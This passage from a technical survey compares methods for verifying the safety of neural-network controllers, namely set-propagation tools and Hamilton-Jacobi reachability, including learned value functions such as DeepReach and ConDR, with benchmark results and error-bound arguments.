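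Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) added this method to the NNV toolbox in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. The method is exact when a ReLU network controls a linear plant in discrete time, but every neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of stars. To stop this growth, the user can replace all the stars after each step with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them.

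The test of both versions used an emergency braking system whose state is the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. Methods based on plain intervals and polyhedra lost the link between speed and braking force and became too conservative after two steps. Exact stars took 831 seconds for 50 steps, while the version with the hull took 104 seconds and lost almost no accuracy.

*Linear relaxation* keeps the link between state and command by bounding the command between two linear functions of the state and substituting them into the plant's equations. In the cart example, the command lies between 0.5x + 0.25 and x, so the next position lies between 0 and 0.5x − 0.25. That gives [0, 0.5] again, without splitting. The upper line x comes from the relaxation slope of 0, which gave a poor command range earlier. The slope of 1 gave the exact command range but would put the cart's lower limit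 at −0.5, so choosing the slope that is best for the network alone can loosen the bounds on the closed loop.

Linear bounds alone are not enough for plants with nonlinear dynamics. A *Taylor model* describes the state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that contains the error. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN-Reach, a tool that combines Taylor models of the plant with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. If the result is too loose, the tool splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel.

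Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to apply Taylor models to the network as well. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) satisfies a simple differential equation. If g(s) = σ(sx), then

dg/ds = x g (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(x)

A tool for differential equations can thus compute a neuron's output by following g from s = 0 to s = 1. For example, when x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Each layer becomes a stage with its own equations, and the plant's equations follow the last stage. A layer of N neurons needs 2N variables, which would be impractical on a grid, but Ivanov and colleagues report that the Taylor-model tool Flow* can handle a few hundred variables.

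They applied this to Mountain Car, a task with two state variables in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way up a hill. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Because the network reacts very differently to different starting positions, they divided the starting range into 13 intervals and proved that the car succeeds from 12 of them, in about three hours of total computing time. The proof failed for the leftmost interval, so whether the car succeeds from there remains open.

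*Interval embeddings* need the least computation of these methods. They give the lower and upper limits of each state variable their own differential equations, so a plant with n variables becomes a system with 2n. Each lower limit moves at the lowest velocity possible when its variable is at that limit and the others are anywhere in the box. A single simulation of the doubled system then encloses every trajectory. However, the enclosure is still a box, so it loses accuracy in ways that stars do not.

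*Hybrid zonotopes* give exact results for a ReLU network with a known linear plant in discrete time. A zonotope is a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The hybrid version adds vectors whose multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1, and can also impose linear equations on the multipliers. The two-valued multipliers act as switches for the ReLU neurons, so one formula can represent all the pieces that exact stars would list separately. The formula grows steadily with each neuron and each step, but checking whether the set touches the failure set requires a mixed-integer solver, whose running time can be exponential in the number of switches.

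### The wrapping effect

Enclosing a set in a box adds states that the plant cannot reach, and the next step moves those states along with the real ones. This is the *wrapping effect*, and it is clearest under rotation. If a square with sides of 1 metre turns by 45 degrees, the new upright box around it has sides as long as the square's diagonal, 1.41 metres, and an area of 2 square metres. Four such steps multiply the area by 16, although the true set is still a square of 1 square metre.

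Shorter steps make the problem worse. Turning the square through the same 180 degrees in eight steps of 22.5 degrees multiplies the area by 72, and the factor approaches 535 as the steps get shorter. A star set avoids this problem because turning it only turns its vectors. But the wrapping returns if the user takes an interval hull after every step. In the braking test the hull did little harm, probably because the equations for distance and speed hardly rotate the set.

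Lin and colleagues correctly note that a Hamilton-Jacobi solver avoids wrapping error entirely, since it never has to describe the tube as a geometric object. But interpolation errors on a grid also accumulate from step to step, and they can shrink the tube, whereas wrapping can only enlarge it.

Another way to avoid wrapping is to skip the intermediate sets. Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, treat the whole loop as a function from the initial state to the state at time t. Their tool, DeepNNC, simulates chosen initial states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound what happens between them. They report that it was on average 56 times faster than the second version of Verisig and that its results are sound at any stage of the search. But the proof requires the Lipschitz constant to be a true upper bound on the slope, and the tool estimates it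 by multiplying the steepest slope found between samples by a safety factor. If the function is steeper than this estimate between samples, the tool can classify an unsafe set as safe.

### Why going backwards is harder

To find all unsafe starting states by set propagation, we would like to start at the failure set and work backwards. For the jumping cart, this means finding every x for which x − π(x) equals a given position. Every cart between 0 and 1 metre lands at position 0, while only a cart at x = 1.2 lands at 0.2. When we propagate forwards, most neurons' signs are usually fixed across a small box of states, but when we propagate backwards, we don't yet know where the predecessors are, so almost any sign pattern may be relevant.

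Tran and colleagues call backward analysis of such loops generally intractable. To find the highest safe speed for their car, they started from a speed they had proved safe and raised it until the proof failed. This gave a limit of 26 metres per second for obstacles 90 to 100 metres away, and 4 metres per second for those 10 to 20 metres away. The true limits may be higher, because a failed proof does not mean the car would crash.

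Their conclusion is too strong for linear plants with small ReLU networks. A hybrid zonotope can describe all pairs of states and commands over a bounded region, and requiring the next state to lie in the failure set adds only linear constraints. The resulting backward set is exact, though the solver may need a long time to use it.

In continuous time, a tool can also work backwards from the failure set by following dx/dt = −f(x, π(x)). It still runs the network forwards, because the command depends on the present state. The method fails if the controller updates its command only every tenth of a second, because the command then depends on an earlier state that the reversed calculation has not yet reached. Reversal is also less accurate when the controller stabilizes the plant. Such a controller draws trajectories together, so the reversed motion spreads them apart and magnifies errors in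 the enclosure.

A Hamilton-Jacobi solver works backwards in time without inverting anything, because it only uses the network's commands at the grid nodes. However, it has to compute those commands at every node.

### A direct comparison on the rover

Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0 on a simplified version of the rover task. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steered the rover towards a goal behind a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. The estimate of the rover's state could be wrong by up to 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. The Hamilton-Jacobi grid had 100 points per axis. For NNV, the researchers cut the obstacle into 100 slices by heading, then ran the dynamics in reverse from these slices and took an interval hull at every step.

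| Horizon (s) | Hamilton-Jacobi tube (m²·rad) | Tube from the rover's speed alone (m²·rad) | NNV 2.0 tube (m²·rad) | NNV 2.0 relative to Hamilton-Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 44 | 51 | 1.86 times |
| 1 | 40 | 79 | 95 | 2.38 times |
| 1.5 | 58 | 123 | 162 | 2.79 times |
| 2 | 83 | 178 | 261 | 3.15 times |
| 2.5 | 115 | 242 | 365 | 3.17 times |

At the longest horizon, the NNV tube covers 29% of the state space and the Hamilton-Jacobi tube covers 9%. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all the horizons. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation took about 27 seconds on one graphics processor, including the time to compute the bounds on the network.

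The tube computed from the rover's speed alone ignores the network and serves as a baseline for the other two. The rover drives at 1 metre per second, so in 2.5 seconds it cannot hit an obstacle whose centre is more than 3.5 metres away. Marking every state within that distance as unsafe, whatever the heading, gives a tube of 242 m²·rad. NNV's tube is 1.5 times that size and exceeds the baseline at every horizon in the table, so in this configuration NNV's analysis of the network gave no tighter bound than the rover's speed alone.

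The result is evidence against taking an interval hull at every step of a turning vehicle's motion, and weaker evidence against set propagation in general. When Lin and colleagues ran NNV without the hull, the ratio at 1 second fell from 2.38 to 2.04, but after that time the number of sets grew too fast to continue.

The comparison also covers only one task, which the developers of the competing method chose and ran. The task has three state variables, which suits a grid, and it involves finding a tube around an obstacle, which Hamilton-Jacobi solvers compute directly. NNV is designed to run forwards from a small initial set. The ratios also treat the smaller tube as the better one, but the grid calculation can leave out unsafe states, so a small part of the difference could come from those omissions.

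### Results of the 2026 competition

Developers of set-propagation tools compare their tools on neural network controllers each year, in a category of the ARCH workshop's friendly competition. Four tools took part in 2026: CROWN-Reach; CORA, which uses a polynomial version of zonotopes; JuliaReach, which combines Taylor models with zonotopes; and immrax, which uses embeddings. NNV did not take part. The twelve tasks have two to twelve state variables each and 23 instances in total. Some require verifying safety, and others require verifying that the system reaches a goal.

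According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach proved 14 instances, found counterexamples for seven and left one undecided. CORA proved 13 in full and one for a smaller initial set, refuted seven and left two undecided. JuliaReach proved 11 and refuted four. The table gives proof times for nine of the instances.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4 s | 0.6 s | 4 s |
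| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, adversarial training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | no result | no proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller initial set only | no proof | no result |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
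| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 58 min | no proof |

The number of state variables explains little of this. CORA verified the quadrotor in half a minute, while the two tasks that no tool fully solved have only four variables each. The cart-pole controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool has to analyze 500 steps. CORA did so after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each variable, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

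In the docking task, the permitted speed grows with the distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear rule, but CORA's sets also grew out of control while its simulations stayed stable. The spacecraft also has little margin, starting only 0.007 metres per second below the speed limit in the worst corner of the initial set. The problem would fit on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid with 100 points per axis, but that margin would be smaller than one grid cell.

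How a network was trained matters as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation networks have the same architecture and task, but CORA took 180 times longer on the one with ordinary training. CORA's developers had trained the other on sets of states instead of single points, so its commands vary less across a box.

These results provide little evidence about large networks or poor sensors. None of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons, and the controllers read the true state. Most of the initial sets are small. In the attitude task, for example, each variable's range is 0.01 wide. The eight instances of an aircraft collision-avoidance task fix how the pilot responds to each advisory, although the original specification allows several responses.

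immrax attempted only six instances but was very fast, with a proof for the cruise controller in 0.12 seconds. (For attitude control, the report's table lists a violation and its text a proof.) immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, while the other tools let it update at fixed intervals. For the single pendulum, this changed the verdict. The other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds, and immrax found a violation when it reacts continuously. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation used so far makes the same assumption as immrax.

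### Unlimited horizons

All of these proofs stop at a fixed time. With an unlimited horizon no algorithm can decide safety for every ReLU controller, and the construction with which Schilling and Zimmermann prove this needs surprisingly little. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction of the simulated computer, and three ReLU neurons are enough to test whether the program counter p has reached line k:

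ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

This is 1 when p = k and 0 for every other whole number. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state are enough for the complete machine. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the program.

They also prove that the problem is *semi-decidable* for a class of plants that includes those switching between several linear laws. An algorithm exists that eventually finds any failure, but it may run forever if the system is safe. Until it finds a failure, an engineer knows only that none occurs within the steps it has covered.

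Ivanov and colleagues prove that reachability for a single pass through a sigmoid network is decidable with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights. With more layers, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. These results do not extend to a loop that runs forever.

No general algorithm exists, but some systems can still be proved safe for all time. In the earlier example of a cart on a slope, the worst velocity is zero at x = 1.1 and positive beyond it, so a cart that starts at or beyond that point never reaches the drop. On a grid, one would see V stop changing as the horizon grows. With set propagation, one would look for a set that contains all of its own successors.

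### Matching the method to the task

A Hamilton-Jacobi grid is the natural choice for systems with up to four state variables, and sometimes five, if the engineer wants to know every unsafe starting state. To produce the same map, set propagation would have to cover the state space with small boxes and run a forward proof from each. Dividing the rover's field into boxes 0.2 metres wide and its heading into 100 slices would require 500,000 runs, which would take about two weeks at the 2 seconds CORA needed for its easiest navigation proof. If the rover always starts from the same small area, set propagation is preferable even in low dimensions, because one run may be enough. Beyond six variables, a full grid is infeasible unless the system splits into parts.

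The choice also depends on the shape of the sets. A grid can represent a tube with holes, notches or several separate parts, as long as these features are larger than a cell. Set-propagation tools work best when the failure set has flat sides and the reachable set stays compact. If the network steers some trajectories to the left of a rock and others to the right, a single convex set around both groups contains the rock, and the tool must split the initial set to avoid a false alarm.

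Set propagation is the better choice over long horizons only where the controller makes trajectories converge, so that old errors shrink faster than new ones arise. Otherwise, the number of control steps usually predicts difficulty better than the number of seconds.

The form of the plant model can also determine which method to use. Taylor models need equations, while exact stars and hybrid zonotopes need a linear plant. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver needs only bounds on the velocity at each grid node, which can come from a table or a learned model.

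When a proof fails, the engineer will want to know whether the controller can actually fail. A Hamilton-Jacobi solution with an exact Hamiltonian gives the errors that cause the failure. If the Hamiltonian uses a box of commands instead, the solution gives only the worst commands in the box, which the network may never issue, so they have to be confirmed by simulation. An overlap between a propagated set and the failure set does not identify a trajectory that leads to failure. CORA and CROWN-Reach therefore search for failures by separate simulation, and in the competition they refuted a faulty controller for an airplane with twelve state variables within seven seconds.

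Engineers can also use each approach to check the other. For example, they can take boxes of states that the grid classifies as safe but that lie close to the edge of the tube, and run a set-propagation tool forwards from them under the same assumptions about timing and estimation error. If the tool proves a box safe, that conclusion no longer depends on the accuracy of the grid.

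## Replacing the grid with a trained value function

A grid stores V at every node, which rules it out for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. A neural network can represent V instead, taking a state and a time as input and returning one number. This trained value function is separate from the controller under test. Its size does not depend on a grid spacing, but it can overestimate or underestimate V, and ordinary training does not favour errors on the cautious side.

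### How DeepReach trains the network

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) introduced the method that later ones build on. In high dimensions nobody has correct values of V to train on, so DeepReach trains the network to satisfy the equation. It draws random states and times, computes the network's residual at each, and adjusts the weights to make the residuals smaller. Automatic differentiation gives the network's exact derivatives, which avoids the differencing errors of a grid.

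Training on the residual alone is not enough, because wrong functions can also satisfy the equation. For example, any constant below the minimum of l satisfies it but marks every state as unsafe. DeepReach therefore adds a second loss term for the difference between V and l at the horizon T, with a weight λ to balance the two terms.

DeepReach first trains the network for 10,000 iterations at the horizon T, where the correct value is known to be V = l. Over the next 100,000 iterations, it gradually extends the range of sampled times from T back to 0 so that correct values can spread to earlier times. Each iteration uses about 65,000 random states.

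The network uses sine activations because the loss depends on V's derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and represents fine detail poorly. When Bansal and Tomlin replaced the sine with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, the mean squared error rose about tenfold.

Their main test was Air3D, the pursuit problem between two identical vehicles, for which the tube has an almost closed-form solution. Its three state variables are the vehicles' relative position in two coordinates and their relative heading. After 16 hours of training, the learned tube had a volume error of 0.43%. This figure seems to count both kinds of misclassification, so it does not show how many unsafe states the network classified as safe.

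Bansal and Tomlin also described the same pursuit using each vehicle's own position and heading, which gives six state variables, too many for a full grid. Training took 17 hours, and the accuracy was about the same. They then added a third vehicle, for nine variables, and the network identified states from which a pursuer can force two evaders to collide. Analyzing one pair of vehicles at a time misses these states. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect to avoid the growth in computation with dimension in general, but they suspect that V has a simple structure for many robots. They acknowledge that prediction errors make it difficult to guarantee safety.

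### Building in the terminal condition

The values at the horizon determine all earlier ones, but in DeepReach they keep shifting during training, because the network only learns them approximately. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed this problem by changing what the network has to learn:

V(x, t) = l(x) + τ · NN(x, t), where τ = T − t is the time left

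At τ = 0 this equals l for any weights, so the second loss term and λ are no longer needed. For the cart that rolls towards a drop at 0.6 metres per second, V = x − 0.6τ, and the network only has to output −0.6 everywhere.

The improvement was largest in a rocket-landing problem with six state variables, where the tube contains the states from which the rocket can reach a small landing zone. Singh and colleagues applied a statistical correction to the learned set, using the method from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), which tests V with simulated runs. The share of the state space that remained in the set after this correction rose from 0.4% to 33.4%. A variant without the factor τ, V = l + NN, reached only 11.7%, so most of the gain came from making the condition exact.

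Their test with a bicycle robot among five obstacles shows that a picture of a tube can mislead. DeepReach's tube covered 92% of the reference volume and the new method's covered 95%, so the two looked much alike. But the correction, which depends on V's worst errors, left 41% of the state space verified as safe for DeepReach and 61% for the new method. Singh and colleagues suspect that the narrow gaps between obstacles, where V is hard to learn, caused the difference.

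### Adding labels from simulated runs

In high dimensions the residual often gives too weak a training signal, so later methods also train on labels, which are approximate values of V from simulation. They compute the labels by model predictive control, which simulates many possible command sequences and keeps the best. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* trains the network in three phases, first on the labels alone, then on the labels and residuals together, and finally with extra weight on errors that make V look too safe.

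*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends this to games with an opponent. For each sampled state, the opponent plays the move given by the current network's gradient. The other player tries random inputs around a nominal one, keeps the best, and searches again around it. The lowest l along the best run becomes the label. If the run stops before the horizon, the minimum also includes the network's value at the last state, so the network's errors can enter the label. *MADR* collects one set of labels with the controller searching and another with the disturbance searching.

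The labels can be too low or too high, depending on which inputs the search varies. If it varies only the controller's actions, every run it finds is achievable, so an imperfect search gives a label that is too low, which is cautious. In a test of a fixed network, the search varies only the estimation error and the disturbance. V is then the minimum over all possible runs, so a search that misses the worst run gives a label that is too high. Labels for a fixed network are therefore upper bounds on V, and training could account for this by penalising the learned function only where it exceeds a label.

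### Changing the Hamiltonian

These methods usually solve for the best possible controller, so running the published code unchanged does not test a given neural network controller. To test one, the engineer has to replace the Hamiltonian in the loss with the closed-loop Hamiltonian or its lower bound H_low. The rest of the training can stay the same.

When the analysis includes estimation error, computing the command sets adds to the training time. Lin and colleagues needed 17 microseconds per state to bound the commands of the rover's network. At that rate, bounding the commands at 65,000 new states in each of 100,000 iterations would take about 31 hours, nearly twice as long as training on Air3D. The engineer can instead compute the command sets once for a fixed pool of states and draw every training batch from it. A pool of ten million states would take about 3 minutes. The value network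 might fit the pooled states better than the states between them, so the engineer should then measure the residual on states outside the pool.

### What a small average residual hides

Training reduces the average error over random points, but safety depends on the worst error. Suppose the rover drives straight at 1 metre per second in a 20-by-20-metre field with one post of radius 0.1 metres. Let l be the distance to the post's surface, capped at 0.2 metres. The cap doesn't change which states are safe.

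Suppose that training has achieved nothing and V = l at all times. The residual is nonzero only within 0.3 metres of the post's centre, and only for headings towards the post. About 23 of the 65,000 states in a batch meet both conditions, and the average residual is about 0.0002. Yet every state outside the post counts as safe under this V. For a rover 3 metres from the post and heading straight for its centre, with 5 seconds left, the true value is −0.1, but the network returns +0.2.

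*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that if V is too high by b at some state and never exceeds l, then the condition ∂V/∂t + H ≥ 0 must fail along a trajectory from that state, and the violations must add up over time to at least b. The proof is for a free controller, but a similar argument works for a fixed one along its worst trajectory. In the example, the condition fails by 1 per second during the last 0.3 seconds before the rover reaches the centre, which accounts for the whole error of 0.3. These violations barely affect the average, because the trajectories pass through such a small part of the state space.

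DeepReach's loss also treats positive and negative residuals alike, so nothing stops V from ending up above the truth.

Jang and Xiao prove a stronger result for a free controller without a disturbance. If a function has the right values at the horizon and satisfies the equation everywhere except on its creases, it lies at or above the true V, so any error overstates safety. Their proof relies on the Hamiltonian being convex in ∇V, which holds because it is a maximum over commands.

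For a fixed network controller, the direction reverses because the Hamiltonian is a minimum and therefore concave in ∇V. The mirrored argument puts such a function at or below the true V, as with the false solution W on the windy track. But this offers little protection in practice, because a trained value network has nonzero residuals over whole regions, and its V can become too high wherever ∂V/∂t + H is negative.

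### What the convergence theorem assumes

In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) proved that if the training loss goes to zero, so does V's largest error on any bounded region, whatever algorithm reduces the loss. The loss in this theorem is the largest residual anywhere plus the largest error at the horizon. DeepReach minimises averages instead, and Hofgard warns that doing so may not lead to the true value function.

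The theorem also assumes that V has derivatives everywhere and satisfies the equation in the ordinary sense, which is not true in many safety problems. On the windy track with 2 seconds left, V has a sharp peak at the centre. A sine network is smooth, so if it is close to V it must level off near the peak, where its residual is about 0.04. The network's largest residual therefore cannot go to zero, however closely it fits V, and the theorem does not apply.

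A companion theorem guarantees that networks with an arbitrarily small loss exist, provided that V's gradient doesn't change arbitrarily fast, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Hofgard also assumes that sampling can approximate the largest residual to any accuracy, which would be hard to ensure in the example with the post. The theorems give no error bound for a loss that is small but not zero, so such a bound needs a separate argument.

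The same paper's experiments do support focusing on the largest residual. A DeepReach network for Air3D was visibly less accurate when the two vehicles faced each other. Hofgard trained the network on the largest sampled residual for about 5 more minutes, which reduced the maximum error left after 16 hours of ordinary training.

### Training towards a subsolution

*ConDR* gives up on matching V exactly and aims slightly below it. It builds one of the two subsolution conditions, V ≤ l, into the network's output:

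V = l − τ · softplus(NN), where softplus(y) = ln(1 + e^y)

Softplus is always positive, so V stays below l while time is left and equals l at the horizon. This makes the network slightly inaccurate where the true V equals l, as for a cart that drives away from the drop, because its output can approach l but not reach it before the horizon.

The other condition is D ≥ 0, where D = ∂V/∂t + H. No such formula enforces this condition, so training has to. The main loss term, max(0, ε − D), is zero once D reaches a chosen margin ε. If the network's D falls short of ε by less than ε, it still satisfies D ≥ 0.

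On its own, this term would let V fall until every state counted as unsafe. A second term prevents that by penalising the smaller of |D − ε| and l − V, which is zero only if D equals the margin ε or V equals l. This condition corresponds to the equality in the original equation. A third term, with a weight of 0.15, discourages values of D above ε. It helps the optimiser but also penalises some correct answers, such as D = 0.6 when the cart drives away from the edge at 0.6 metres per second.

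Apart from this third term, the target is the exact solution of a shifted problem:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H − ε, l − V } = 0

The paper proves that this solution, V_ε, satisfies **V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V**. The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original equation. The lower bound holds because V − ετ satisfies both inequalities of the shifted problem, and V_ε lies at or above every function that does. In the example of the cart and the drop, a margin of 0.02 gives V_ε = x − 0.62τ, so for T = 2 the edge of the tube moves from 1.2 to 1.24.

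This theorem applies to V_ε, not to the trained network, which only approximates it. The network is unsound at any unsafe state where the error left after training raises its value above zero.

### ConDR against DeepReach and MADR

The ConDR paper compares the method with DeepReach and MADR on four systems over a horizon of 1 second. The systems are Air3D, its six-variable version Air6D, a nine-variable system of three cooperating vehicles, and a thirteen-variable quadrotor that has to avoid a cylinder. All the baselines had the exact terminal condition. The margin was 0.085 for the quadrotor and 0.02 for the other systems.

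| Measure | System | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled points that break a subsolution condition | Air3D | 25% | 49% | 1% |
| | Air6D | 52% | 50% | 3% |
| | Three vehicles (9 variables) | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| | Quadrotor (13 variables) | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Unsafe states called safe | Air3D | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
| | Air6D | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Collisions from safe starts, simple pursuer | Air3D | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
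| | Air6D | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Collisions from safe starts, learned adversary | Air3D | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| | Air6D | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Collisions from unchecked starts | Three vehicles | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| | Quadrotor | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

Violation rates near 50% are consistent with a residual that has no preferred sign. ConDR clearly changes the sign but has less effect on the size of the violations. Compared with DeepReach, it lowered the 99th percentile of violation size across sampled points by 32% to 41% on the three larger systems, and by almost 80% on Air3D.

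For the systems with nine and thirteen variables, there is no exact solution to compare with, so nobody knows how many unsafe states the networks classify as safe. That number can't be determined from a violation rate of 3%, as the example of the post in the field showed. Even the reference solution for Air3D has errors, because it was computed on a grid with 81 points per axis.

The false-negative rate, the share of unsafe states called safe, also varies between training runs. On Air3D, four of ConDR's five networks had no false negatives, so the average of 0.09% comes from one network with a rate of about 0.45%, twice DeepReach's average. An engineer who trains one network for a system without a reference solution cannot tell whether it has false negatives. ConDR's average false-negative rate is lower than DeepReach's, but it calls slightly more safe states unsafe, with 0.71% of safe states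 misclassified on Air3D against 0.59% for DeepReach.

The collision tests use V as a *safety filter*. A simple controller flies straight until V drops to zero, and then a command computed from ∇V takes over. On Air6D, 7.8% of runs with ConDR's filter ended in a collision with the learned adversary, although every run started from a state that the reference solution classified as safe. Without a filter, the rate was 16%.

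Mislabelled states are unlikely to explain this, because only 0.06% of unsafe states were labelled safe. More likely, ∇V often gave the wrong command or the filter took over too late. The adversary also came from a DeepReach network and had not been optimised against ConDR, so one optimised against it might cause more collisions. When a fixed controller is tested, no command comes from V, but a wrong gradient would still distort the Hamiltonian.

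For the two larger systems, the starting states were chosen only to be some distance from the failure set. Failure may have been unavoidable in some of those runs, so only the differences between the methods are informative.

### Is it more than a shift?

Marking states as unsafe up to some positive threshold c, instead of zero, also makes DeepReach more cautious. With thresholds that limit false negatives to 1%, ConDR's tube is 2% smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D and marginally larger on Air6D, so by this measure a simple shift gives much of the benefit. ConDR has a larger advantage in the filter tests. To avoid all collisions on Air3D, the baselines needed a threshold of at least 0.03 and intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. Choosing c this way also requires a reference solution, which the larger systems lack.

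Removing parts of the method one at a time on Air3D shows what each contributes:

- With only the new output formula and DeepReach's symmetric loss, V lay at or below the truth at 91% of states instead of 66%, and collisions fell from 4.6% to 1.9%.
- With the one-sided loss but no term against the useless solution, the network called every state unsafe. Its filter was then always in control, yet 35% of runs ended in a collision, because the gradient carried no useful information.
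- With all the terms but a margin of zero, the false-negative rate was 0.21%, almost the same as DeepReach's. The margin is therefore essential.

Adding MADR's labels to ConDR made it less sound. V was at or below the true value at 74% of Air3D states with the labels, compared with 96% without them. The developers attribute this to the labels pulling V away from the subsolution.

### Using the margin to absorb model errors

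The margin can also cover errors in the model. If D is at least ε under the modelled Hamiltonian, and the true Hamiltonian differs from it by at most ε, then D is still at least zero for the real system. This is a second theorem in the paper, and it follows from adding the two bounds.

For a neural network controller, the error could lie in the command range. In an earlier example, a faulty bounding tool gave the cart a top speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.6, and the tube ended at 1.0 instead of 1.2. With a margin of 0.1, the exact solution of the shifted problem is x − 0.6τ even with the faulty range, so the tube ends at 1.2. If V were steeper, the margin would have to be larger, because the Hamiltonian multiplies an error in the velocity by ∇V.

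The developers tested this on Air3D and Air6D by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower by a fraction M, while the filter still used the original speeds. They trained networks with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each network's collision rate held steady until M roughly reached its margin, then rose. With a margin of zero, the filter failed almost as quickly as DeepReach's. The overlap between the learned and the true tube fell roughly in proportion to the margin, so protecting against larger model errors means classifying more safe states as unsafe.

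### Maximising the safe set

Jang and Xiao also train a subsolution, but they stop V from sinking in a different way. Their loss rewards high values of V and penalises D when it falls below a margin of 0.02. The penalty's weight rises or falls during training to keep the share of violations near 0.1%. In principle the largest subsolution is V itself, at least on the safe set, so the learned set should grow towards the true one from inside.

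The network has four outputs, each kept below l by nearly the same softplus formula, and V is the largest of them. This works because the maximum of subsolutions is also a subsolution. Training also searches for the states and obstacle layouts with the worst violations and trains on them repeatedly. On held-out points, this search cut the violation rate from 0.22% to 0.08%, while using more random points instead cut it to 0.16%.

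A single network covers many obstacle layouts. Jang and Xiao cap l at a distance δ, as in the example with the post. A robot with top speed v can then ignore obstacles farther than vτ + δ, because it cannot get close enough for them to affect the capped value. The network therefore takes only the nearby obstacles as input, up to six of them, and merges any others into larger ones, which makes the result more cautious.

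In the nine settings that needed no merging, the network for a car with three state variables classified no unsafe state as safe, within the tolerance of the reference grid. It recovered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set, and the car never collided in simulation. In a separate test, the network recovered about 0.2 percentage points more of the safe set with symmetric training throughout, but it classified some unsafe states as safe, and the car collided in 0.14% of runs.

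The method did less well in crowded scenes. With eight obstacles it recovered 86% of the safe set, and in one cluttered scene it labeled 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All 784 errors involved merged obstacles larger than any in the training data, and a check on the input range would have caught them. Two of 48,000 runs with eight obstacles also ended in a collision despite starting from truly safe states. As with ConDR on Air6D, the commands derived from V were wrong at those states even though the tube was correct.

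For a quadrotor with ten state variables, collision rates ranged from 0.004% to 0.16%, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. No exact solution was available here either, so Jang and Xiao used simulation to find states from which at least one of 1,027 command sequences avoided every obstacle. The network recovered 99.5% of these states in sparse scenes and 79% in dense ones.

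These rates are much lower than ConDR's, but the tasks are different. Jang and Xiao have no disturbance or opponent, and they start their test runs from states that the network classifies as safe. Either method would need the closed-loop Hamiltonian to test a given controller. In both, the condition on D remains a training target that holds at most sampled points, and Jang and Xiao state that they do not claim their method is sound.

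## Proving error bounds for a trained value function

A trained value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation only approximately, and training measures the error only at sampled points. To prove anything about the function, an engineer needs a bound δ on the error that holds at every state and time. The engineer can then expand the learned tube enough to make it sound.

### From a residual to a value

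As before, let D = ∂V/∂t + H for the trained V, and let τ = T − t be the time left. A subsolution must satisfy D ≥ 0. Suppose that V satisfies only the weaker bound D ≥ −δ, and that both this bound and V ≤ l hold everywhere.

The earlier proof for subsolutions needs only one change: V may now fall along an allowed trajectory, but by at most δ per second. It can therefore exceed the lowest l on that trajectory by at most δτ, which gives

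**trained V ≤ true V + δτ**

The true value is zero or less at every state in the true tube, so the trained value V is at most δT there. The set where V is at most δT therefore contains the whole true tube. *ConDR* derives the same result by showing that V − δτ is a subsolution.

The bound can be exact. In the example of the cart and the drop, the earlier candidate x − 0.5τ has D = −0.1 and puts the edge of the tube at 1.0 for T = 2. Raising the level from 0 to 0.2 moves the edge to 1.2, its true position.

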